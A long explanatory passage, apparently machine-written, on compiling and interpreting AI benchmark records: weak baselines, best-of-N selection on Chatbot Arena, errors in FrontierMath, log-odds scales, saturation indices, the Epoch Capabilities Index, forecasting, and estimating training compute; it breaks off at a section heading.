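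Papers were still using weak baselines a decade after the warning. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019) reviewed papers that used Robust04, one of the same collections, and found that 36 of them, a third, had baselines below the median system in the collection's original evaluation. Lin (2018) attributes the problem to researchers' freedom to choose which methods they compare with. In language processing, by contrast, Lin writes that papers copy earlier results into a table and add their own, so each paper continues a shared leaderboard.

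Copying results from one paper to the next has its own risks, as Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers often reported that a new loss function (the error measure that training tries to reduce) had more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. Some of the low scores for the old method seem to go back to a 2016 paper that used only a small fraction of the available image pairs in each training step, such as 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32 images. Most later papers cited these low scores instead of running the old method themselves.

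Musgrave and colleagues reran 13 loss functions, plus one combined with a technique for choosing training examples, on three image collections. They used the same network and image processing for all of them. For each, they ran 50 rounds of search for good settings using only the training classes, then trained ten times with the best settings and averaged the results. The table gives the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the right class.

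| Image collection | Before metric learning | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best method from 2016 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 51.1% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars196 | 46.9% | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Stanford Online Products | 50.7% | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The 2006 method accounts for most of the improvement on all three datasets, and no newer method beat it on the bird images. The reruns aren't perfectly neutral, because one loss function did much better on the bird images with larger batches than the common setup allowed, but that one method's result isn't enough to support the trend.

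A tally exposed this problem in text retrieval, but it would not have done so in metric learning, because the scores in those papers did rise. One widely cited paper used a stronger network than its competitors used. Others cropped training images in a more elaborate way than they described. Many also checked accuracy on the test images during training and reported the best value, which fits the method to the test. A curve of record scores from these papers would show some real improvement in complete systems, mixed with overfitting, and it would be wrong to credit the rise to better loss functions.

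Results on network pruning, which shrinks a trained network by removing parameters, were too scattered to show whether the field had progressed. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, collected results from 81 papers. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs in 195 combinations, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers didn't compare their method with any earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared it with just one.

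The numbers were hard to compare even when the labels matched. "Pruned %" meant the share of parameters removed in some papers and the share remaining in others. Three papers gave the number of operations AlexNet needs to process an image as 371 million, 724 million and 1.5 billion. Blalock and colleagues also pruned more than 800 networks themselves. In one experiment, they trained the same design twice with different settings and applied two pruning methods to each copy. The two methods did about equally well on the first copy, but one was clearly better at heavy pruning on the second. They conclude that many methods shrink networks considerably with little loss of accuracy, but that the published results aren't enough to tell which is best or how much the newer ones add.

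When compiled results include weak baselines, one old method has several scores, and the low ones come from papers that propose something new. Leaving out re-implementations removes most of these low scores. If the method's original score is missing or out of date, the best well-documented rerun is safer than an average, because an average keeps part of the error from the weak runs.

### Publishing only the best score

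A correctly reported score from a fair test can also mislead if the developer tested many versions and published only the highest result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studies this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses and its opponents' strength. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead over another model means winning about 64% of the votes between the two.

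The site let developers test unreleased models privately. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. If a developer tests *N* versions and publishes the one with the best measured score, the published score is

max(*ŝ*<sub>1</sub>, …, *ŝ<sub>N</sub>*),

where *ŝ<sub>i</sub>* is the measured score of version *i*. Its expected value is above that of a single score, even if all the versions are equally good, because the maximum picks out good luck.

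To show the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's operators disputed the size of the effect. They point out that the two scores for the identical model have overlapping confidence intervals, and that the simulated gain of 100 points depends on how much variation the simulation assumes. They estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expect it to fade as new users vote on the released model. They also say that any developer may test privately, under a policy that has been public since March 2024.

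Both sides agree that picking the best of many versions raises the score, but they disagree mostly about how much the scores vary. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 is on average 1.54σ above the mean and the best of 50 is 2.25σ above it. The gain of 100 points from ten versions that Singh and colleagues simulated therefore requires a σ of about 65, and their other simulated gain, about 50 points from 20 versions, requires about 27. LMArena's figure of 11 points from 50 tests corresponds to a σ of about 5.

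Luck in the voting could plausibly produce the lower values of σ, but a σ of 65 would require real differences between the versions. A developer who finds and releases a better version has earned the higher score. Fresh votes correct only for luck, so LMArena's reply is convincing on that point. It doesn't fully answer the complaint about fairness, because a developer who tests 27 versions has more chances to find a good one than a developer who tests one.

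The argument also assumes that the developer releases the version it tested. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entry was a special version tuned to appeal to voters, as the site's operators acknowledged in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Under its April 2026 policy, the site, now called Arena, requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and it removes the score if they turn out to differ. Developers may still test several versions, but scores from private tests count as preliminary until enough new votes come in, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

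Scores in papers get no such correction. If a team trains ten networks and publishes only the luckiest result, that score stays in the tally unless somebody retests the network. The compiler can at least note how many versions the paper mentions and whether it reports an average or a maximum. This matters most for record scores, which are more likely than others to be partly due to luck.

### Errors in the test itself

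All of this assumes that correct answers are marked as correct. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's newsletter announcing the change, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), reports that scores rose across the board and rankings stayed similar.

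That pattern makes sense if most of the errors made the test reject right answers. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI corrected 12 of 50 problems and removed 7. If no model could get a point on those 19, the highest possible score on the old version was 62%. The errors would then have lowered every model's score without changing the ranking much.

*FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, lists GPT-5.5 at about 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. Leaving out the public examples, that is 17 of 48 problems before and about 30 of 41 after. Gaining a point on all 12 corrected problems would take the model from 17 to 29, so the corrections could explain nearly all of the jump, but only if it solved practically every corrected problem. This is more likely than it may seem, because an AI-assisted review is most likely to find a wrong answer where AI can work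 out the right one. Different settings or luck may also have contributed.

Flawed tasks are also common in benchmarks other than FrontierMath. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, checked each task's instructions, software environment and grading rules for conflicts and wrong answers. It found major problems, which make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor problems in another 15.1%. The share with major problems was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%) and highest in medicine (41.5%) and safety (42.2%), where grading is often less clear-cut.

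Some of these findings are false alarms. When people checked 56 of the major ones, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. The agent also misses errors. In a test where it could read records of earlier attempts at the tasks, it found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had fixed independently. The 25.7% figure could therefore be too high or too low.

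Leaving out the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some rankings. Removing any group of tasks that most models fail would raise the average, so the rise alone does not show that the flagged tasks were faulty. Wang and colleagues tested whether their agent had simply flagged the tasks that models failed, and report that this did not explain its extra findings.

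### When old and new scores can share a curve

Scores from two versions of a test can go on one curve if the same answers would get the same marks under both. When a test changes, the person compiling the results can sometimes make the scores comparable again, depending on what changed.

Grading errors are the easiest to fix. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems of the old FrontierMath. The grading program for one was wrong, so Epoch AI regraded its saved answers. The other problem was itself wrong, which made the old answers useless, so Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% and adjusted their scores. If a new version of a benchmark only removes questions, the compiler can recalculate the old scores from the results for each question, provided the testers published them.

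When test conditions change, models that were already tested need to be rerun. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as much text to work with on FrontierMath, because more and more of them were running out. It reran only some recent, high-scoring models. A curve that combines the new scores with older models' original ones may overstate progress, since some of the older models might also have done better with the higher limit. Arena took a more thorough approach in autumn 2026, when it changed how it measures agents' reliability on the command line. It announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that it would publish scores recalculated under the new definition.

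If reruns are impossible, converting the old scores with a formula can be very inaccurate, as the Tier 4 figures show. If the errors capped scores at 62%, dividing an old score by 0.62 should give the new one. For GPT-5.5 this predicts 57%, about 15 points below the score Digital Applied lists. Adding a fixed number of points is no better, because a model that solves few problems has less to gain from corrections than one that solves most of them. Scores for several models on both versions can show whether the ranking held, but they rarely justify an exact conversion.

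Without reruns, the safest solution is to end one curve, start another and mark the date of the change on the chart. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares Fable 5's 88% on the revised Tier 4 with a score below 10% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on the old version in early 2026. Fable 5 is clearly the better model, but part of the gap comes from the corrections. If Fable 5 had taken the old test and solved 88% of the sound problems and none of the faulty ones, it would have scored about 55%.

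## Drawing the record curve and reading progress from it

To draw the record curve, the compiler sorts the comparable results by date and keeps each one that beats all earlier results. For example, the top-1 accuracies of five ImageNet models, in date order, are 63% for AlexNet (2012), 84.4% for the largest EfficientNet (2019), 90.2% for Meta Pseudo Labels (March 2020), 91.0% for CoCa (May 2022) and 86.0% for ViT-5 (2026). The first four are records, but ViT-5 is not. It also wouldn't set a record among models trained only on the competition's images, because MOAT-3 had already scored higher.

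The line should stay flat between records and jump on the date of each new one. A sloping line from EfficientNet to Meta Pseudo Labels would put the best score in late 2019 at about 87%, which none of these models had. If several results share a date, only the best of them can be a record, and a tie with the old record doesn't count. If someone dates a record too late, another model may have passed it by then, and the record disappears from the curve.

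### Raw scores, error rates and log-odds

The vertical axis can show the raw score, the error rate or the log-odds of a right answer. For an accuracy *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% is as big a step as going from 1% to 2%.

The choice can reverse the story. The table shows how much each winner of the ImageNet competition improved on the previous year's.

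| Year | Top-5 error | Gain in percentage points | Share of remaining errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 0.12 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 0.57 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 0.39 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% | 0.61 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% | 0.66 |

Progress in 2015 was the weakest since 2011 in percentage points but the strongest of any year by the other two measures. Someone looking only at the percentage-point column would report a slowdown.

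Percentage points make sense if every extra right answer is worth the same, as it might be to a company that pays people to fix a classifier's mistakes. Log-odds are usually better for tracking methods over a long period, because benchmark scores tend to rise in an S-shape (slowly, then quickly, then slowly again), and log-odds make that curve nearly straight. But they exaggerate small differences near 0% and 100%. On a 1,000-item test, going from 998 right answers to 999 raises the log-odds about as much as going from 500 to 667. A claim that progress has sped up or slowed down is much safer if it holds on more than one scale.

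### Floors and ceilings

Interpreting a score also requires knowing the test's floor and ceiling. Ott and colleagues point out that random guessing gets 50% on a test with two equally common answers, so the floor is 50%. If nine tenths of the items have the same answer, a program that always gives that answer scores 90%. The ceiling can be below 100% because errors in the answer key cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Errors in the old FrontierMath Tier 4, for instance, may have capped scores at about 62%.

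One way to allow for both limits is to calculate

adjusted score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

On a four-option test in which 5% of the official answers are wrong, the floor is 25% and the ceiling is about 95%. A score of 60% is halfway from floor to ceiling, and 88% is nine tenths of the way. The assumed ceiling matters most near the top. A model at 94% has one point left to gain if the ceiling is 95% and six if it is 100%. Human performance is a poor substitute for the ceiling because ImageNet models passed human performance in 2015 and kept improving.

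Ideally, Ott and colleagues write, somebody would set the floor for each benchmark with a trivially simple program and the ceiling with human experts. Nobody has done that for most of their 3,765 benchmarks, so they compared each improvement with the benchmark's own history instead. Their relative improvement for record *i* is

*r<sub>i</sub>* = (*R<sub>i</sub>* − *R*<sub>*i*−1</sub>) / (*M* − *A*),

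where *R<sub>i</sub>* is the new record, *R*<sub>*i*−1</sub> the old one, *M* the last record in the series and *A* the first. Suppose a benchmark has had records of 60, 66, 72 and 75, and then a model scores 90.

| Record | Relative improvement before the 90 | Relative improvement after it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | starting point | starting point |
| 66 | 6/15 = 0.40 | 6/30 = 0.20 |
| 72 | 6/15 = 0.40 | 6/30 = 0.20 |
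| 75 | 3/15 = 0.20 | 3/30 = 0.10 |
| 90 | | 15/30 = 0.50 |

The new record halves every earlier value, even though the earlier models haven't changed. The values for a benchmark always add up to 1, whether its record rose from 10 to 90 or from 90 to 91. The measure can therefore be used to find when a benchmark's gains came, but not to compare their size between benchmarks. Ott and colleagues used it to map thousands of records by date, and saw a slight cluster of large relative improvements in language processing around 2018 and 2019. Later records will have shrunk those values on any benchmark that was still in use when they collected the data.

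### Three shapes of curve

Ott and colleagues also sorted record curves by shape. They took 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks (some benchmarks have several metrics), each with at least five entries over at least a year. They rescaled the curves to run from 0 to 1 and grouped them with a self-organising map, a neural network that places similar curves together. The 460 curves in the largest group rose fairly steadily. Another 378 came close to their final level early and then hardly rose. The remaining 241 stayed almost flat for a long time before jumping sharply.

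A curve can plateau early even if models haven't mastered the task. Because of the rescaling, a curve that stopped at 60% looks the same as one that stopped at 99%. Ott and colleagues give three possible reasons for a plateau: methods stopped improving, researchers lost interest, or scores reached the benchmark's ceiling. The results below the curve can help tell these apart. If many papers still report scores but none sets a record, lack of interest isn't the reason.

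Records missing from Papers With Code can also make steady growth look like a long plateau followed by a jump. Ott and colleagues still conclude that progress on individual benchmarks is hard to predict, and many papers would have to be missing to explain all 241 jumps.

### Records set by chance

A record can also rise when methods aren't improving at all, because the curve keeps the lucky results and drops the unlucky ones. Suppose that a test has 1,000 items and that every method has a true accuracy of 80%, the share it would get right on an endless supply of similar items. The standard error of a single score is

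√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.26 percentage points.

On average, the best of 10 such scores is too high by 1.54 standard errors, and the best of 100 by 2.51 standard errors. The record will therefore be about 82% after 10 methods and about 83% after 100.

If equally good methods come out one after another and their scores differ only by chance, the *i*-th has a 1/*i* chance of setting a record. The expected number of records among *n* methods is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which is about 3 for 10 methods and 5 for 100. A chart of 100 such methods would show about five records, increasingly far apart, and a reader might mistake them for the progress of a maturing field.

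These figures assume that the methods' errors are independent, but they usually aren't, because the methods are tested on the same items. If the 1,000 items happen to be hard, all the scores fall together, which doesn't put one method ahead of another. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, to about 1 point for the best of 10 methods and 1.6 points for the best of 100.

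A new record is more likely to be due to chance on a small test such as GPQA Diamond, where a score near 80% has a standard error of about three points. Even that figure may be too low. The position paper *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that the usual formula gives error bars that are too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

If both models' results on each item are public, the compiler can check a new record by looking only at the items where the old and new record holders differ. Suppose the new model beats the old one by one percentage point on a 1,000-item benchmark. It alone got 35 items right, and the old model alone got 25 right. If the models were equally good, the difference between these two counts would have a standard error of about √60, or 7.7 items. The difference of 10 is only 1.3 times that, so the record could easily be luck. Most papers don't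 publish results item by item, which leaves the compiler with only a rough margin of error.

### When a benchmark saturates

Luck matters more as the top scores move closer together. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, using 60 text benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated.

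They measure saturation with an index based on the five best scores. If *s*<sub>1</sub> is the best score, *s*<sub>5</sub> the fifth best and *n* the number of test items, the index is

*S* = exp(−*R*²), with *R* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>) / SE

and SE = √( [*s*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>) + *s*<sub>5</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>5</sub>)] / √*n* ).

*R* compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in that gap. It is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its uncertainty and close to 0 when the gap is relatively large. Akhtar and colleagues count values of 0.7 and above as high saturation.

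An ordinary standard error divides the variance by *n* before taking the square root, but this one divides it by the square root of *n*. If a test has 10,000 items and the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 90%, the formula treats the test as if it had only 100 items. This gives a standard error of 4 points and an index of 0.78, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 items, the standard error would be 0.4 points and the index practically zero.

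Akhtar and colleagues made this choice to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, and they tested how much it matters. The two versions rank the benchmarks similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, but of the five saturation levels, they assign the same one to only 18% of the benchmarks. The index is therefore a reasonable way to rank benchmarks by saturation, but the finding that 29 of the 60 have high or very high saturation depends much more on the formula.

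The index also doesn't measure how far the scores are from the ceiling. It uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so a very hard test on which five models all score about 5% would look saturated too. A record curve makes it easy to see whether the best score is near the ceiling or far below it.

High saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, at 54.5% of those more than five years old compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. That difference isn't statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included other properties. The other was the number of test items, with larger tests less saturated. Part of that link is built into the saturation index, because more items mean a smaller standard error, which lowers the index for the same scores.

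Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks that required free answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and benchmarks with items written from templates did not differ significantly from the rest. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Hiding the test questions didn't seem to help, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private tests, which is too few to rule out a benefit. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

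Once a benchmark is saturated, new records on its curve are weak evidence of progress. Ott and colleagues warn that the remaining gains increasingly come from tuning methods to the benchmark's quirks. The compiler can mark the date when the top models can no longer be told apart and stop calculating a rate of progress there.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single record curve for language models covers a long period well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many benchmarks together instead. They give each model *m* a capability *C<sub>m</sub>* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D<sub>b</sub>* and a slope *α<sub>b</sub>*, and assume that

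score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α<sub>b</sub>*(*C<sub>m</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The formula is a straight line on the log-odds scale, where the log-odds equal *α<sub>b</sub>*(*C<sub>m</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*).

This connects models that were never tested on the same benchmark. For example, suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2. On the easier one, an old model scores 50% and a middle model 88%. On the harder one, the middle model scores 12% and a new model 50%. A score of 88% has log-odds of 2, so the middle model is one unit above the easier benchmark's difficulty and one unit above the old model. By the same reasoning, it is one unit below the new model, so the new model is two units above the old one.

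Nobody knows the slopes in advance, and one shared model isn't enough to estimate them along with the capabilities and difficulties. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing those scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1.

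The method is less reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, and it is hard to estimate a test's difficulty when nearly all scores are close to zero. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated these difficulties. Their result also depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight, even though the questions and answers stayed the same.

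A bigger simplification is to give each model a single capability, which can hide its strengths and weaknesses in different areas. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, on a later version of the scale, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

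Putting every model on one scale let Ho and colleagues draw a record curve across the lifetimes of several benchmarks and estimate gains in training efficiency. The record rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They extended the line to October 2028 and projected a capability of about 4.4, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues translated a score of 4.4 into a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a set success rate. They estimated 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Even if progress on the scale stays linear, the forecast of what models can do is uncertain by a factor of more than ten.

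### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI keeps a version of this scale up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. The two reference models are 0.84 units apart on the scale of Ho and colleagues, so the trend of 0.55 units a year on that scale equals about 13 index points a year.

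To find out whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and selected the 17 that had set a record. It fitted two connected straight lines to those 17 points, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, with the record rising by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after.

The evidence for faster progress is fairly good. Epoch AI repeated the analysis on resampled data and got a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two speeds. In about 80% to 90% of another set of resamples, two lines fit the data better than one, even after a penalty for the extra complexity.

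The date is less certain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also didn't compare the bend with a smooth curve that gets steadily steeper, so the change may have been gradual. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, just after the interval ends. They can't have caused a bend in April, but they could have contributed to a gradual acceleration. Epoch AI later found that the record for reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

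Ho and colleagues found a similar bend in April 2024, but the speed-up of 1.95 times fell just short of the factor of two they required to count an acceleration as detected. When they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Their result isn't independent support for Epoch AI's, because both analyses use much of the same data.

In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry at Epoch AI changed the index to a Bayesian model. This method starts with a range of plausible values for each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, then narrows the ranges to fit the benchmark scores. It gives each AI model a probability distribution, which Epoch AI used to estimate a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it was more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The change moved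 index scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

Tim H (2026) soon criticized the new version in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Clipping means replacing a perfect score with a slightly lower one. It is common when working with log-odds, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. The replacement value is somewhat arbitrary and can matter a lot. A score of 99% has log-odds of 4.6, while 99.9% has 6.9. Perfect scores become more common as benchmarks saturate, so anyone who uses such an index should check whether a different replacement value changes the ranking of the top models.

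### Extending the curve into the future

The simplest forecast extends the record curve at its recent rate. On a single benchmark, this soon gives impossible values. Between 2011 and 2015, the winning ImageNet error fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points a year. A straight line through the 2011 and 2015 results gives an error of about −2% for 2016.

Extrapolating in log-odds keeps the forecast error between 0% and 100%, but the forecast can still be wrong. The winners gained 0.56 a year on that scale over the same period, and continuing at that rate would have given an error of 1.2% in 2017. The 2017 winner's error was 2.25%, nearly twice as high. Wrong labels and ambiguous photographs may explain part of the gap, since both limit how low the error can go.

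A linked scale has no ceiling, and forecasts on it have been more accurate, at least over short periods. The table compares forecasts based on the slopes from Epoch AI's analysis of the 149 models with later records. Each forecast starts at the latest record and adds the slope multiplied by the time elapsed.

| Starting record | Slope (points a year) | Date of check | Forecast | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
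| GPT-4 Turbo, 127.3 (April 2024) | 8.3 | 18 November 2025 | 140.7 | 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.6 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 9 November 2026 | 169.1 | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The forecast from April 2024 was badly wrong. OpenAI's o1 passed 140.7 in December 2024, eleven months earlier than predicted. The forecast for June 2026 was almost exactly right, but by November the same line was about five points too low. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the slope was 13 to 18 points a year, which gives a range of about 167 to 172 for November, and Fable 5.2 scored above that range too.

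Part of the November miss may come from changes to the index. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores as new results come in, and GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in Lee's article but 169 in Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar shift, the miss shrinks from five points to about two. Epoch AI does put Fable 5.2 above the earlier trend for reasoning models in the newsletter, but adds that it is only one data point. A forecaster could make a cleaner check by saving the whole table on the day of the forecast and later comparing it with scores calculated in the same way.

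Ho and colleagues ran a similar test with a cut-off of September 2024. Their straight line slightly underestimated progress over the following year, and every model that later raised the record was a reasoning model. They chose that date as a hard case because it fell just before developers changed how they trained models, but a forecaster at the time could not have known it was one.

The interval around a fitted slope is therefore too narrow to use as a forecast range, because it assumes the line continues and shows only how precisely the past points determine it. A more realistic range comes from making the same kind of forecast from several earlier dates, using only the data available then, and measuring the errors. For the index, that range would have to include the 13-point miss from April 2024. Four years of records are too few to show how often such a change in speed happens, so forecasts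 several years ahead deserve much less confidence than the seven-month forecast that did well.

Forecasters also benefit from knowing what has been pushing the record up. Ho and colleagues mention that slower growth in training compute could bend the line downwards, and that AI systems that help with AI research could bend it upwards. To estimate the effect of a compute slowdown, a forecaster needs to know how much compute the earlier records took.

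## Estimating training compute when the paper does not report it

Older papers rarely give a total for training compute. Researchers competed on accuracy, and Hernandez and Brown note that most research still reports gains in performance rather than efficiency. But the papers usually state the details needed to repeat the training: the network's layers, the image size, and the number of training images and epochs (passes over the training data). Many also name the chips and the training time. The AlexNet paper, for instance, gives no compute total but reports about 90 epochs on 1.2 million images, which took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards.

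Many papers leave out even these details. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) examined 1,058 papers to study how performance depends on computing power, and found that many gave no computational details at all. They dropped three benchmarks, two for small images and one for speech recognition, because too few papers reported the necessary information. Outside image classification, few papers gave enough detail to calculate the number of operations in one pass through the network.

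Thompson and colleagues therefore used two substitutes for training compute. The first was the number of operations in a single pass through the network, which does not account for how many images the network trained on. The second was the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the training time, which does not account for how much of that speed the training used. On ImageNet, the first measure implied that halving the error rate takes about 2<sup>9</sup> (512) times as much computing, while the second implied about 2<sup>14</sup> (roughly 16,000) times as much. Some of that gap may be noise, since the 95% interval for the first exponent ran from 7 to 13.9.

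Sometimes the easiest solution is to ask the researchers. Hernandez and Brown got the training details they needed for EfficientNet by writing to its authors. Otherwise, the compiler can estimate training compute by counting operations or from the hardware used.

### Counting the operations

Operation counting uses the formula

training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × epochs × examples.

A forward pass runs one example through the network to produce a prediction. In training, a backward pass then works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. For each layer, it calculates how the layer's weights affect the error and how the layer's inputs affect it. The previous layer needs the second result for its own calculation. Each of the two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so processing an example in training takes about three times as many operations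 as the forward pass alone.

The factor isn't exactly 3 for every network. The first layer has no layer before it, so it can skip half of the backward pass. When Epoch AI measured a simple network, the backward pass took as many operations as the forward pass in the first layer and twice as many in the others. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives a backward-to-forward ratio of three to one for later layers if the network has no heavy convolutions and trains on small batches. These exceptions rarely matter for deep networks trained on large batches.

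The forward pass is harder to find, because most authors don't state its cost. Epoch AI estimates it as twice the number of connections in the network, since each connection requires one multiplication and one addition. In a standard language model, each parameter acts about once on each token (a word or part of a word), so the number of connections is close to the number of parameters. The formula then becomes

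training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Doubling the parameter count to estimate the FLOP for a forward pass gives far too low a figure for image networks. Their convolutional layers apply the same small set of weights at many positions in the picture, so they have far more connections than parameters. For AlexNet, which has 61 million parameters, this method gives 122 million FLOP, about a twelfth of the true figure. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parts, so the compiler should count only the parameters active for a given token.

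### Working from the hardware

The hardware method uses the formula

training compute = seconds × chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because chips spend some time moving data or waiting for it. Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed 0.3 when they couldn't work it out from a paper. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend 0.3 for large language models and 0.4 for other models, but say they are uncertain which value is best. Hobbhahn measured utilisation on one type of Nvidia chip and mostly got values between 0.3 and 0.75. The values for two network designs were below 0.04, probably because the measuring software miscounted the operations in some of their layers.

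In Epoch AI's worked example, a model trained for 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. With 86,400 seconds in a day and a utilisation of 0.3, the estimate is

2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

The peak speed depends on the number format. The V100 reaches 125 trillion FLOP per second only when it multiplies 16-bit numbers on special circuits. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic its peak is about 15.7 trillion, which would reduce the estimate to 1.0 × 10<sup>21</sup>. If a paper names the chip but not the format, the estimate could be off by a factor of eight.

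Totals that papers do report are also worth checking. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017), which introduced the Transformer design behind today's language models, reports 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP for its smaller model. That total is 12 hours on eight P100 chips multiplied by 9.5 trillion FLOP per second for each chip. This speed is close to the P100's peak, so the figure assumes almost perfect utilisation. At a utilisation of 0.3, the total would be about a third as large, so a tally that mixes the reported figure with estimates made at 0.3 overstates the Transformer's compute about threefold relative to the other models.

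### AlexNet both ways

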